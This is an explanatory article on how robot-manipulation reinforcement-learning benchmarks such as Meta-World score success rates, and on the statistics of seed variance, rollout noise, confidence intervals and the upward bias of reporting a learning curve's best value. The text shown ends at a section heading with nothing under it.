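# Noisy success rates in reinforcement-learning benchmarks: seeds, smoothing and best-value reporting

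## How robot-manipulation benchmarks measure and report success

A robot-manipulation benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as opening a drawer or pushing a puck to a target, on which researchers compare methods for training robots. The usual score is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes its task. Researchers average over attempts, tasks and repeated training runs to get one percentage per method, and many then choose a single point in training to report. Both chance and the researchers' choices affect the published figure, so two papers can report different success rates for the same method even if each follows its own rules correctly.

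### Basic terms

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error. At each time step, it receives an observation, which for a robot arm typically contains the positions of the hand and nearby objects, and chooses an action, such as a small movement of the hand. It then receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over a whole attempt.

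An episode, or rollout, is one attempt by a policy at a task. It starts when the scene resets and ends when the policy succeeds or reaches the time limit. Training takes thousands of episodes or more.

Training also depends on chance. The network starts from random weights, and the policy tries partly random actions to discover what works. A training seed is the number that fixes this randomness for one run. Researchers who report "ten seeds" have used the same method to train ten policies from scratch, and the resulting policies can differ a good deal in skill.

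During a run, researchers test the current policy on a set of episodes at regular intervals. Each of these times is called an evaluation point, and a copy of the policy saved at a given time is called a checkpoint. Plotting the test results against training time gives the learning curve.

### Meta-World and the choice of success over reward

Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-World*, presented 50 table-top tasks for a simulated Sawyer robot arm. All 50 share the same arm, the same kind of action (a movement of the hand plus a gripper force) and the same format of observation, so that one policy can in principle learn many of them. MT10 is the suite in which a single policy learns ten tasks at once, with a code in its input that identifies the current task. Sodhani, Zhang and Pineau (2021), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Context-based Representations*, list the ten as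 reaching a position, pushing a puck, picking up and placing a puck, opening a door, opening a drawer, closing a drawer, pressing a button from above, inserting a peg sideways, opening a window and closing a window. (The text of Yu and colleagues has opening a box in place of closing a window.)

Although every task has a reward function, Yu and colleagues decided against scoring policies by total reward because its size does not directly show how successful a policy is. They had designed the rewards to make learning possible, with partial credit for approaching, gripping and moving an object, on a scale from 0 to 10 per time step. In the pick-and-place task, an arm that lifts the puck and then holds it far from the goal still collects at least one point per step, so over a long episode it accumulates a respectable total without completing the task. The reward functions have also changed between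 versions of the benchmark, and *Meta-World+* (2025), which standardises the benchmark, warns that results obtained under the two sets of reward functions are not comparable.

Yu and colleagues therefore gave each task a success condition with a yes-or-no answer. For most tasks it is a distance test,

$$\lVert o - g \rVert_2 < \varepsilon,$$

where $o$ is the position of the object, $g$ is its goal position and $\varepsilon$ is a small threshold such as 5 cm. The threshold differs from task to task. Within MT10 it runs from 2 cm for the button to 8 cm for the door, and a few tasks elsewhere in the benchmark use another quantity, such as the angle of a lever.

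The result is easy to read and means roughly the same thing for a drawer as for a peg, but it discards information about how close each attempt came. With a threshold of 5 cm, a puck that stops 4.9 cm from its goal counts as a success and one that stops at 5.1 cm counts as a failure. The threshold can also differ from the one used for the reward. In the pick-and-place task, success begins at 7 cm, but the full reward of 10 begins only at 5 cm.

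### When an episode counts as a success

The distance test applies to a single time step, but an episode has hundreds of them, so a protocol also needs a rule for combining the per-step results into one outcome. For an episode of $H$ steps, $c_t$ equals 1 if the condition holds at step $t$ and 0 otherwise.

The most lenient rule counts an episode as a success if $c_t = 1$ at any step. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses this rule and attributes it to the original Meta-World protocol. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (Joshi, Xu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the rule in its rebuild of the Meta-World tasks for a faster simulator, and notes that it is less restrictive than requiring success at the end of the episode. *SOLE-R1* (2026) points out that a robot succeeds under this rule even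 if it lifts an object briefly and then loses it. *MemCorr-DP* (2026) stops the episode at the first success, which gives the same result.

*Chunking the Critic* (2025) also tests on Meta-World but judges success only by the final step, $c_H$, on the grounds that this is closer to what a robot must do in real use. The success conditions in *Video2Sim2Real* (2026) likewise apply at the end of the episode. They cover the hand as well as the object, so the hand must have let go after a grasping task but still be holding the container after a pouring task.

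Other benchmarks count a success only if the result lasts. In *ManiSkill* (2021), a cabinet door must reach 90% of its range and then stay still for a period. *BiGym 2.0* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a suite of household tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, requires every success condition to hold for one second, or 50 consecutive control steps. In its plate, cup, cutlery and block tasks, the episode ends as a failure if an object touches the floor.

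A last group of scores measures time. On its tasks outside Meta-World, *CoMPS* (2021) reports the share of the episode that the robot spends in the success state, so a score of 0.3 means that the robot spent 30% of the time in that state, not that 70% of attempts failed. Cho and Sun (2024), in *Hierarchical Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Automated Macro-Action Discovery*, count every step from the moment the task is completed, so finishing sooner gives a higher score.

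Three invented episodes of 500 steps show how much these rules can differ. In the first, the arm pushes the puck too hard and it slides across the goal area during steps 201 to 220. In the second, the puck reaches the goal area at step 301 and stays there, and in the third it does the same at step 481.

| Rule | Slides across | Arrives at 301 | Arrives at 481 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition holds at any step | 1 | 1 | 1 |
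| Condition holds at the final step | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Condition holds for 50 steps in a row | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of steps at the goal | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Share of steps from first success onwards | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

A policy that produced these three episodes equally often would have a success rate of 100% under the first rule, 67% under the second and 33% under the third. For the same set of complete episodes, the any-step score is never lower than the other two. Either the final-step score or the hold score can be the higher of the two. For example, a robot that keeps the puck in place for a second and then knocks it away passes the hold rule but fails the final-step rule. The last row is odd because the careless push gets the best score of the three episodes.

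Cho and Sun trained their method and a rival, SD, on ten Meta-World tasks, tested both on five new ones, and scored the same runs in two ways. The first rule counted time from completion, and the second counted each completed episode as 1, however late the completion came. One version of their method scored 0.64 on the training tasks under the first rule and 0.73 under the second, while SD scored 0.42 and 0.60. On the new tasks, their method scored 0.13 and 0.30, and SD scored 0.05 and 0.06. Switching from the first rule to the second therefore reduced the lead over SD from 0.22 to 0.13 on the training tasks but increased it from 0.08 to 0.24 on the new ones. Five seeds are too few to measure those leads precisely, but the difference between a method's two scores comes only from the scoring rule.

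The time limit also affects success rates, and it varies between papers. Yu and colleagues ran Meta-World episodes for 500 steps, *MemCorr-DP* allows 200, and Sodhani and colleagues set a limit of 150. Under the any-step rule, a longer limit can't lower a given policy's success rate, because it only adds chances to reach the goal, but under the final-step rule it may raise or lower the rate.

### From single episodes to a published score

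Researchers score each episode 0 or 1, then average the scores. Sodhani and colleagues describe their procedure in unusual detail in the paper that introduced CARE, a method in which the policy uses a written description of each task to decide how to combine several learned summaries of the scene. They trained CARE and its competitors on MT10 for 2 million steps per task, with ten seeds, and tested every policy once every 10,000 steps per task, which gives 200 evaluation points.

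Let $X_{s,j,k,e}$ be the outcome of one test episode, equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure. The index $s$ stands for the training seed (1 to 10), $j$ for the evaluation point (1 to 200), $k$ for the task (1 to 10) and $e$ for the episode (1 to 5). The first average runs over the five episodes and gives the success rate of one run on one task at one moment:

$$\hat p_{s,j,k} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{e=1}^{5} X_{s,j,k,e}.$$

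The second runs over the ten tasks and gives one learning curve per run:

$$Y_{s,j} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} \hat p_{s,j,k}.$$

The third runs over the ten seeds and merges the ten curves into one:

$$\bar Y_j = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{s=1}^{10} Y_{s,j}.$$

The published score is the highest point of that merged curve, the best average value:

$$B = \max_{1 \le j \le 200} \bar Y_j.$$

Each point $\bar Y_j$ is based on 5 × 10 × 10 = 500 episodes, and the whole curve on 100,000. But a single task in a single run gets only five episodes, so its success rate can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. One lucky episode raises that rate by 20 percentage points, the run's average by 2 points and the merged curve by 0.2 points at that evaluation. The last step takes a maximum, whereas the other three take averages, and the maximum of noisy values tends to fall at a point where luck raised the success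 rate.

### The choices at each stage

Five test episodes per task is at the low end. *Meta-World+* uses 50 per task, one for each goal location, and Zhang and colleagues test most of their checkpoints on 100. Joshi and colleagues take the success rate from training episodes as these finish, with no separate test, because their simulator runs so many copies of each task in parallel.

A plain average across tasks gives each task equal weight and hides how success is spread. A score of 0.5 on MT10 may come from a policy that always solves five of the ten tasks and never solves the others, or from one that solves each task half the time. Yu and colleagues report an "average maximum success rate" and chart the maximum for each task. If a researcher takes each task's maximum before averaging, the maxima can come from different points in training, and the average may be higher than any single policy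 achieved.

Sodhani and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues trained each method with ten seeds, Zhang and colleagues trained most of theirs with three, and *SOLE-R1* uses three seeds in simulation and one on real robots. Papers also differ in whether the number after the "±" sign is the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the runs, or the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of their mean. The standard error equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. CARE's score on MT10 is 0.84 with a standard error of 0.051. With ten runs, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.16, so individual runs typically differed from the mean by much more than 0.051.

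Testing twice as often doubles the number of values from which the maximum is taken. Sodhani and colleagues call the evaluation frequency an implicit hyperparameter (a setting that the researcher fixes by hand), and they held it constant for all the methods they compared. Longer training also adds values. Sodhani and colleagues also report scores after 100,000 and 500,000 steps per task, when the curve has 10 and 50 points instead of 200.

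**Smoothing.** Many researchers smooth a learning curve before they plot it or read a score from it. A moving average of width $w$ replaces each point by the mean of the last $w$ points,

$$\tilde Y_j = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=0}^{w-1} \bar Y_{j-i}.$$

Sodhani and colleagues take the maximum of the 200 values without smoothing them first. With a smoothing window of $w = 10$, every value on their curve would combine the results of ten successive policies.

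**The reported point.** Suppose that a method has two runs and three evaluation points. The first run scores 0.60, 0.80 and 0.70, and the second scores 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. The merged curve reads 0.70, 0.75, 0.65, and at least four defensible summaries follow from it and from the runs behind it:

- The best average value is 0.75.
- The peak score, which takes each run's own best checkpoint and then averages, is 0.80.
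- The final point is 0.65.
- The last-window mean, here over the last two points, is 0.70.

The peak score can never be lower than the best average value, because it uses each run's own best point in training, while the best average value uses the same point for all runs.

Joshi and colleagues chose to report the average over the last five epochs of training (an epoch is one round of data collection and updating) instead of the maximum, which some earlier work had used. Zhang and colleagues average the scores of the last five checkpoints of each run and then take the mean over runs. They explain that they don't use the best checkpoint because finding it would require looking at results from the same test episodes used to compute the score.

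## Probability theory: why a success rate is noisy

All of these summaries start from success rates on a limited number of episodes. The rate varies between tests of the same policy, and it also varies when researchers train the same method with a new seed. Probability theory gives the size of both effects, but the answer depends on details of the test, such as whether the objects start in new positions each time.

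### The variance of a success rate

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines a policy's true performance as its expected result over a distribution of environments. For a robot arm, these environments differ in things like the objects, their positions and the lighting. In a pass-or-fail test, the true performance is the probability $p$ that the policy succeeds in an environment drawn at random. Researchers never observe $p$, so they estimate it with $\hat p$, the success rate over $n$ episodes.

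The outcome $X$ of one episode is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so its mean is $p$. Since $0^2 = 0$ and $1^2 = 1$, the mean of $X^2$ is also $p$, and the variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = p - p^2 = p(1-p).$$

The variances of independent episodes add up, so the number of successes in $n$ episodes has variance $np(1-p)$. Dividing the count by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

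The square root of this is the standard error of the success rate.

| Episodes | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Standard error at p = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.224 | 0.164 |
| 50 | 0.071 | 0.052 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.037 |
| 500 | 0.022 | 0.016 |

With five episodes, a policy that succeeds half the time typically scores about 22 percentage points too high or too low. Halving the error takes four times as many episodes, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

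An MT10 score mixes ten tasks with different success probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_{10}$. If every task gets the same number of episodes and there are $n$ in total, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\bar p(1-\bar p) - \operatorname{Var}(p_k)\right],$$

where $\bar p$ is the mean of the ten probabilities and $\operatorname{Var}(p_k)$ is their variance across tasks. Putting the average score into the simple formula therefore gives an upper limit. A policy that succeeds 84% of the time on every task has a standard error of 0.052 over 50 episodes. One that always solves eight tasks and solves the other two 20% of the time also averages 0.84, but its standard error is only 0.025, because eight of the ten tasks contribute no chance at all.

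### What 0 out of 5 and 5 out of 5 mean

Small tests often produce scores of 0% or 100% even when the policy's true success rate is neither. In a five-episode test, a policy with a true rate of 84% succeeds in every episode 42% of the time, since $0.84^5 \approx 0.42$, and a policy with a true rate of 50% does so once in 32 tests on average. A policy with a true rate of 20% fails all five episodes about a third of the time.

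A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. The procedure behind a 95% interval should produce a range that contains the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The Wald interval, the simplest, extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the observed rate:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

The Wald interval fails for extreme results. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), on AI agents that operate computers, points out that the interval shrinks to zero width when every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails. With 5 successes out of 5, the interval is therefore exactly 100%, with no margin of error.

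The Wilson interval avoids this by working out the standard error at each candidate value of $p$ instead of at $\hat p$. It contains every $p$ that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the observed rate. Solving that condition gives, with $z = 1.96$,

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end is the value of $p$ at which a result at least as good as the observed one has probability 2.5%, and its upper end is the value at which a result at least as bad has that probability. For 5 successes out of 5, the lower end solves $p^5 = 0.025$, which gives 0.48.

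| Method | Interval for 4 of 5 | Interval for 5 of 5 | How often it contains a true rate of 0.84 (n = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.45 to 1.15 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 55% |
| Wilson | 0.38 to 0.96 | 0.57 to 1.00 | 97% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.28 to 0.99 | 0.48 to 1.00 | 99.7% |

The Wald interval for 4 successes in 5 episodes extends past 100%, and when the true rate is 0.84, five-episode Wald intervals fail to contain it almost half the time. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* recommends the Wilson interval and describes its coverage as close to 95% with as few as three rollouts. That is right on average but not for every true rate. With five episodes and a true rate of 0.965, the Wilson interval contains the true rate only 84% of the time, because a single failure puts its upper end below 0.965.

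The Clopper-Pearson interval's coverage never falls below 95%, whatever the true rate or number of episodes. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the interval for that reason to certify how often a policy fails. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) objects that it is loose and can require more rollouts than necessary, and the 99.7% coverage in the table supports this. The guarantee is worth the extra width for a safety claim, but the Wilson interval is usually better for describing a benchmark result.

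Ten trials still leave a wide range of plausible success rates. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the Wilson interval for every possible count out of ten, including 0.72 to 1.00 for ten successes, 0.40 to 0.89 for seven and 0.00 to 0.28 for none. Each trial in that paper is a complete round of generating and training a policy, so the intervals describe how reliably the method produces a working policy.

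The choice of interval matters less as the number of trials grows. *VoLo* (2026) ran 42 trials per system on a real robot and used Wilson intervals because the Wald interval is unreliable at low success rates. Its example is π0.5, a robot-control model that succeeded in 14.3% of trials. According to *VoLo*, this result breaks the rule of thumb that $n\hat p(1-\hat p)$ should be at least 5, but the product is about 5.1. The Wald interval for π0.5 runs from 4% to 25% and the Wilson interval from 7% to 28%.

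### Seed variance and rollout noise

These intervals describe one fixed policy. A paper that reports a mean over ten seeds makes a claim about the training method, and training adds a second layer of chance. Let $P_s$ be the true success rate of the policy trained with seed $s$, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ be the mean and variance of $P_s$ over all possible seeds. A test on $n$ independent episodes gives a result that scatters around $P_s$ with variance $P_s(1-P_s)/n$. The two variances add, so the mean over $S$ seeds has variance

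$$\frac{\sigma^2}{S} + \frac{w}{Sn}, \qquad w = \mathbb{E}[P_s(1-P_s)] = \mu(1-\mu) - \sigma^2.$$

The first term comes from seed variance and the second from rollout noise. Adding seeds reduces both terms, but adding episodes reduces only the second.

In Sodhani and colleagues' ten runs of CARE on MT10, the success rate averages 0.84 with a standard deviation of about 0.16, or a variance of about 0.026. Each run's success rate at a given moment is measured over 50 episodes. If those episodes are independent, rollout noise contributes at most $0.84 \times 0.16 / 50 \approx 0.0027$ to the variance, a standard error of 0.052 for a single run. Rollouts therefore explain about a tenth of the variance, and differences between the trained policies explain the rest. (The comparison uses variances because standard deviations don't add.) With unlimited test episodes, the standard error of CARE's mean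 would fall only from 0.051 to about 0.048.

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation behind CARE's 0.16 could plausibly be between 0.11 and 0.29, which puts rollout noise's share of the variance between 3% and 22%.

The split also differs greatly between methods in the same comparison. PCGrad, which adjusts the training updates of different tasks so that they conflict less, scored 0.72 with a standard error of 0.022. Its ten results have a standard deviation of 0.07, and rollout noise over 50 episodes can produce a standard deviation of at most 0.063. Rollout noise could therefore account for up to 83% of PCGrad's variance. More episodes would do little to reduce CARE's standard error but might more than halve PCGrad's.

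Newer MT10 results show why a paper needs to state its number of test episodes. *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (Murthy, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) built on the CARE code and also trained ten seeds per method. Linear scalarization, which adds up the losses of all tasks, scored 0.850 with a standard error of 0.040. Rollout noise would explain at most 16% of the variance between runs with five episodes per task, as in the CARE paper, and at most 80% with one. One episode per task seems more likely, because 19 of the paper's 20 MT10 means are whole hundredths, the pattern that results when ten runs each have a score in tenths.

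### Episodes that are near copies of each other

The formula $p(1-p)/n$ holds only for independent episodes. *CORE-RL* meets this condition by drawing a new starting state and new random disturbances to the robot's observations and actions for every episode. In Meta-World's multi-task evaluation, Yu and colleagues instead fix the positions of objects and goals, to measure whether a policy has acquired the skills rather than whether it can generalise. If the policy is also deterministic, always choosing the same action in the same situation, and the simulator adds no randomness, every episode on a task is identical. Five successes then contain no more information than one, so the lower end of the Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.025, the value for a single success, rather than 0.48, the value for five independent successes.

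Between full independence and exact copies, a correlation $\rho$ measures how similar the outcomes of two episodes on the same task are. The variance of the sum of $m$ outcomes contains $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances, each equal to $\rho\,p(1-p)$. The variance of their mean is therefore

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{m}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

Statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. Dividing the number of episodes by it gives the number of independent episodes that would provide the same information. The table repeats the calculation for CARE with five episodes on each of ten tasks, assuming that episodes on different tasks are independent and that each run draws its own starting positions.

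| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent episodes | Rollout noise in one run, at most | Share of CARE's variance, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 0.052 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 28 | 0.070 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 17 | 0.090 | 31% |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 0.116 | 52% |

With exact copies, the 50 episodes count as ten, and rollouts could explain half of the variance instead of a tenth.

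The meaning of this noise depends on how $p$ is defined. If $p$ is the success rate on one fixed arrangement of objects, a deterministic policy either solves it or doesn't, so a single episode measures $p$ exactly. If $p$ is the success rate across arrangements in general, that arrangement is a sample of one, and repeating it adds no information. When all ten runs share the same arrangement, an easy one raises all ten results together. This error doesn't appear in the spread between runs, so the published standard error doesn't include it.

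Varying the starting positions solves this problem. *Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Cross-Task Policy Guidance* (2025) modifies the Meta-World tasks to randomize the object and goal positions at the start of every episode. *Meta-World+* runs one episode for each of 50 goal locations. If the policy is deterministic, this gives its exact success rate on those 50 locations and a sample of 50 for estimating its success rate over any wider range.

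Sometimes the repetition is deliberate. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) returns objects and goals to the same positions after every episode and hides the goal from the policy, which has 30 attempts to find it from experience. The policy can use what happened in earlier attempts, so the episodes aren't copies, but they aren't independent either, because finding the goal early can improve all the later attempts.

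### How a threshold adds noise

The yes-or-no success condition adds noise of its own, because small differences in distance count for a lot near the threshold and for little elsewhere. Suppose that a puck stops at a distance from the goal that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and that the threshold is 5 cm. The effect of a 1 cm improvement in the average distance then depends on where it happens:

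| Average distance before | Average distance after | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cm | 7 cm | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| 5.5 cm | 4.5 cm | 31% | 69% |
| 3 cm | 2 cm | 97.7% | 99.9% |

The same small change in skill moves the success rate by 38 percentage points in the middle row and by about two in the others. Two seeds that learn nearly the same movement can therefore have very different success rates if they happen to fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

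Away from the threshold, by contrast, real differences barely change the success rate. To detect the improvement from 5.5 cm to 4.5 cm with the same confidence, a researcher who records only successes needs about 1.5 times as many episodes as one who records distances. For the improvement from 3 cm to 2 cm, the factor is about 25, because nearly every episode succeeds both before and after. Whether this second improvement matters depends on the task.

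Pass-or-fail results are also noisy because they have the highest variance of any score between 0 and 1 with the same mean. That variance is $\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the mean. A graded score with the same mean, such as one for partial completion, has a lower variance if some episodes score strictly between 0 and 1.

Success can require meeting several conditions at once. In the box-pushing task in *Chunking the Critic*, the box must end within 5 cm of its target and within 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) of the right orientation. A box that lies exactly on the target but is turned by 30 degrees counts as a complete failure.

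A success rate also depends on the time limit, which acts as a threshold. *Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Cross-Task Policy Guidance* ran Meta-World's hand-written policies for 100 episodes per task. The policy for the Disassemble task succeeded in 50% of episodes with a limit of 150 steps and in 91% with a limit of 200. This gap is about seven times its standard error, too large to be explained by chance. Many of the episodes that failed under the shorter limit would have succeeded with up to 50 more steps.

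In *Curriculum-based Asymmetric Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2022) argue that success rates on Meta-World are very often zero, which makes them a poor guide to how difficult different tasks are to learn. Partly for this reason, they report the average reward for each task instead. Rewards can separate methods that would all score zero, but they don't show whether a method completed the task, which is the problem that led Yu and colleagues to choose success rates. On the reaching task, Huang and colleagues report −50 for their own method and −38 for a competitor. The competitor did better, but readers can't tell from these rewards whether either arm reached its goal.

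### Tasks that a run either learns or never learns

On a single manipulation task, runs of the same method with different seeds may end up with success rates close to 0% or close to 100%, with few in between, rather than forming a bell curve. This can happen because a robot must grasp a peg before it can practise inserting it, and some runs achieve that first grasp by luck early in training while others may never do so.

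In the extreme case, a run learns the task perfectly with probability $q$ and otherwise learns nothing. Its score is therefore 0 or 1, with mean $q$ and variance $q(1-q)$, the largest variance possible for that mean. The mean over $S$ seeds has a standard error of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/S}$, however many episodes the researchers run. With $q = 0.5$ and three seeds, the reported mean can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so it never equals the true value of 0.5. In a quarter of such experiments, all three seeds give the same score, so the reported standard deviation is zero, although the true one is 0.5, the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1.

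Averaging over ten tasks hides much of this. If each run learned each MT10 task independently with probability 0.84, the standard deviation across runs would be $\sqrt{0.84 \times 0.16/10} \approx 0.12$. CARE's observed standard deviation is 0.16, so independent learning would account for about half of its variance. A correlation of only 0.1 between tasks, meaning that a run which fails on one is slightly more likely to fail on others, would account for the rest. All-or-nothing learning of single tasks, with this small correlation, is therefore enough to produce the whole spread, though this doesn't prove that CARE learns that way.

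Sirigiri, de Lara and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity You Can Actually Measure*, give Meta-World results for each seed separately. They trained policies to imitate demonstrations, tested each of 20 checkpoints on 50 rollouts and reported the best checkpoint for each seed. The results for the full set of demonstrations are:

| Task | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Standard deviation between seeds | Rollout noise on 50 episodes |
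|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door open | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Stick push | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Shelf place | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

On stick push, the mean of 0.26 isn't typical of any of the three runs, and the spread is almost three times what rollout noise would produce. Sirigiri and colleagues also train on smaller selections of the demonstrations, and across all seven versions of the experiment, seed 1 scores between 0.42 and 0.46 while the other two score between 0.16 and 0.26. Three seeds are too few to show that the distribution has two peaks, although the scores seem to form two clusters. The gap could also come partly from the test, if the seed number fixes the starting positions as well as the training. On shelf place, the spread is smaller than rollout noise alone would produce. That can easily happen with three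 runs, and the best of 20 results also tends to vary less than a single result.

### More episodes or more seeds

The right remedy depends on the source of the noise.

| Source of noise | More episodes per run | More seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in independent test episodes | Helps | Helps |
| Differences between trained policies, including tasks that some runs never learn | No effect | Helps |
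| A repeated starting position, drawn separately for each run | Helps only if the new episodes use new positions | Helps |
| One starting position shared by all runs | Helps only if the new episodes use new positions | No effect |

Neither remedy recovers the distances that a threshold discards.

For CARE, ten times as many test episodes would lower the standard error from 0.051 to 0.049, and doubling the seeds to 20 would lower it to 0.036. The number of seeds a comparison needs depends on how much success rates vary between seeds and how small a difference it must detect.

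Cost explains why researchers still tend to add episodes. One CARE run takes 20 million training steps over the ten tasks, while 50 test episodes take at most 7,500 steps. If a run costs $C$ steps and an episode costs $c$, the number of episodes per run that gives the smallest error for a fixed budget is

$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{C}{c}\cdot\frac{w}{\sigma^2}}.$$

CARE's figures give a ratio $w/\sigma^2$ of about 4.6. If the researchers had tested each policy only once, at the end of training, the best choice would have been about 800 episodes per run. But they tested at 200 points, so one more episode per test adds 200 episodes to each run. This lowers the optimum to about 55 episodes per test, close to the 50 they used.

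## Probability theory: why the best value on a training curve is too high

If a paper reports the highest of 200 test results taken at different points in training, that score is too high on average, even if each result is unbiased on its own, because the highest result is usually partly due to luck. The size of the error depends mainly on how noisy each result is and how many results there are, and researchers set both when they design the test.

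### From two tests to two hundred

Suppose that a policy's true success rate has settled at 0.84 and that, to keep the arithmetic simple, each test gives either 0.80 or 0.88 with equal probability. A single test then averages 0.84, which is correct. The higher of two tests is 0.80 only when both come out low, which happens a quarter of the time, so it averages

$$0.25 \times 0.80 + 0.75 \times 0.88 = 0.86.$$

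If we increase the number of tests to ten without changing the policy, the highest result is 0.88 in an average of 1,023 out of every 1,024 cases.

A similar argument applies to any curve. Let $p_j$ be the true success rate at evaluation point $j$, let $\hat p_j$ be an unbiased estimate of it, and let $j^*$ be the point with the highest true rate. The highest estimate can't be lower than the estimate at $j^*$, so averaging over repeated experiments gives

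$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_j \hat p_j\Bigr] \ge \mathbb{E}[\hat p_{j^*}] = p_{j^*}.$$

van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves this result and adds that the two sides are equal only if every truly best point is certain to have the highest estimate. On a flat curve every point is truly best, so any independent noise makes the maximum too high.

To find out how much too high, suppose that the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ at each of $K$ points. Each estimate on a flat curve is then $\hat p_j = p + \sigma Z_j$, where the $Z_j$ are independent standard normal draws (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Adding $p$ and multiplying by $\sigma$ don't change which draw is the highest, so

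$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_j \hat p_j\Bigr] = p + m_K\,\sigma, \qquad m_K = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{j \le K} Z_j\Bigr].$$

The inflation, meaning the average amount by which the maximum exceeds the true rate, is the noise of one evaluation point multiplied by $m_K$. All $K$ draws lie below $x$ with probability $\Phi(x)^K$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that one draw does, and this gives

$$m_K = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,K\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\,dx,$$

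where $\varphi$ is the bell curve itself. According to *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls* (2019), this number has no known closed form for general $K$, but a computer can easily calculate it. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random graphs, gives an approximation for large $K$:

$$m_K \approx \sqrt{2\ln K} - \frac{\ln\ln K + \ln 4\pi - 2\gamma}{\sqrt{8 \ln K}}, \qquad \gamma \approx 0.577.$$

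For 200 points the approximation gives 2.79, and the exact value is 2.75.

When a policy with a true success rate of 0.84 is tested on 50 independent episodes, the measured rate at each evaluation point has a standard deviation of 0.052. Averaging ten seeds divides this by $\sqrt{10}$, to 0.016. The table shows how much this noise inflates the best value on the curve. Its last column uses the exact binomial distribution of successes in 50 episodes instead of the bell curve.

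| Evaluation points | $m_K$ | Inflation, ten seeds averaged | Inflation, one seed | One seed, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.031 | 0.097 | 0.089 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 0.045 | 0.142 | 0.123 |
| 2,000 | 3.43 | 0.056 | 0.178 | 0.145 |

With ten seeds and 200 points, a method that succeeds 84% of the time would be reported at about 88.5% on average.

### Which noise counts

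Only noise that changes from one evaluation point to the next biases the maximum upward. If one run learns a better policy than another and stays better, its whole curve is higher, but no point rises relative to the rest of the curve. Multiplying CARE's published standard error of 0.051 by 2.75 would therefore overstate the bias, because most of that error comes from lasting differences between runs.

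True success rates can also rise and fall during training. Suppose that each run's true rate varies around 0.84 with a standard deviation of 0.10, independently at each point and in each run. The inflation of the ten-seed maximum then roughly doubles, from 0.045 to 0.10. Part of this increase is real, because those ten policies were better at that point. But ten new runs would peak at some other point, so the maximum is still too high an estimate of how well the method works at the chosen one.

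### Evaluation frequency as a hidden setting

Because $m_K$ grows with $K$, testing a method more often raises its expected score even if the method doesn't change. The first few tests add the most. On the flat ten-seed curve, going from one test to 20 adds 0.031, while going from 200 to 2,000 adds 0.011. Sodhani and colleagues measured higher scores for three methods when they tested more often. They also consider testing after every update. With 2 million updates, $m_K$ is about 5, and the inflation would be about 0.08 if all the tests were independent.

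Longer training has the same effect. Sodhani and colleagues' curves have 10 points after 100,000 steps per task and 200 after 2 million. On a flat curve, reporting the best of 10 points would add 0.025 to the success rate, and reporting the best of 200 would add 0.045. Some of the apparent benefit of longer training can therefore come from the larger number of tests.

### Why the real inflation is often smaller

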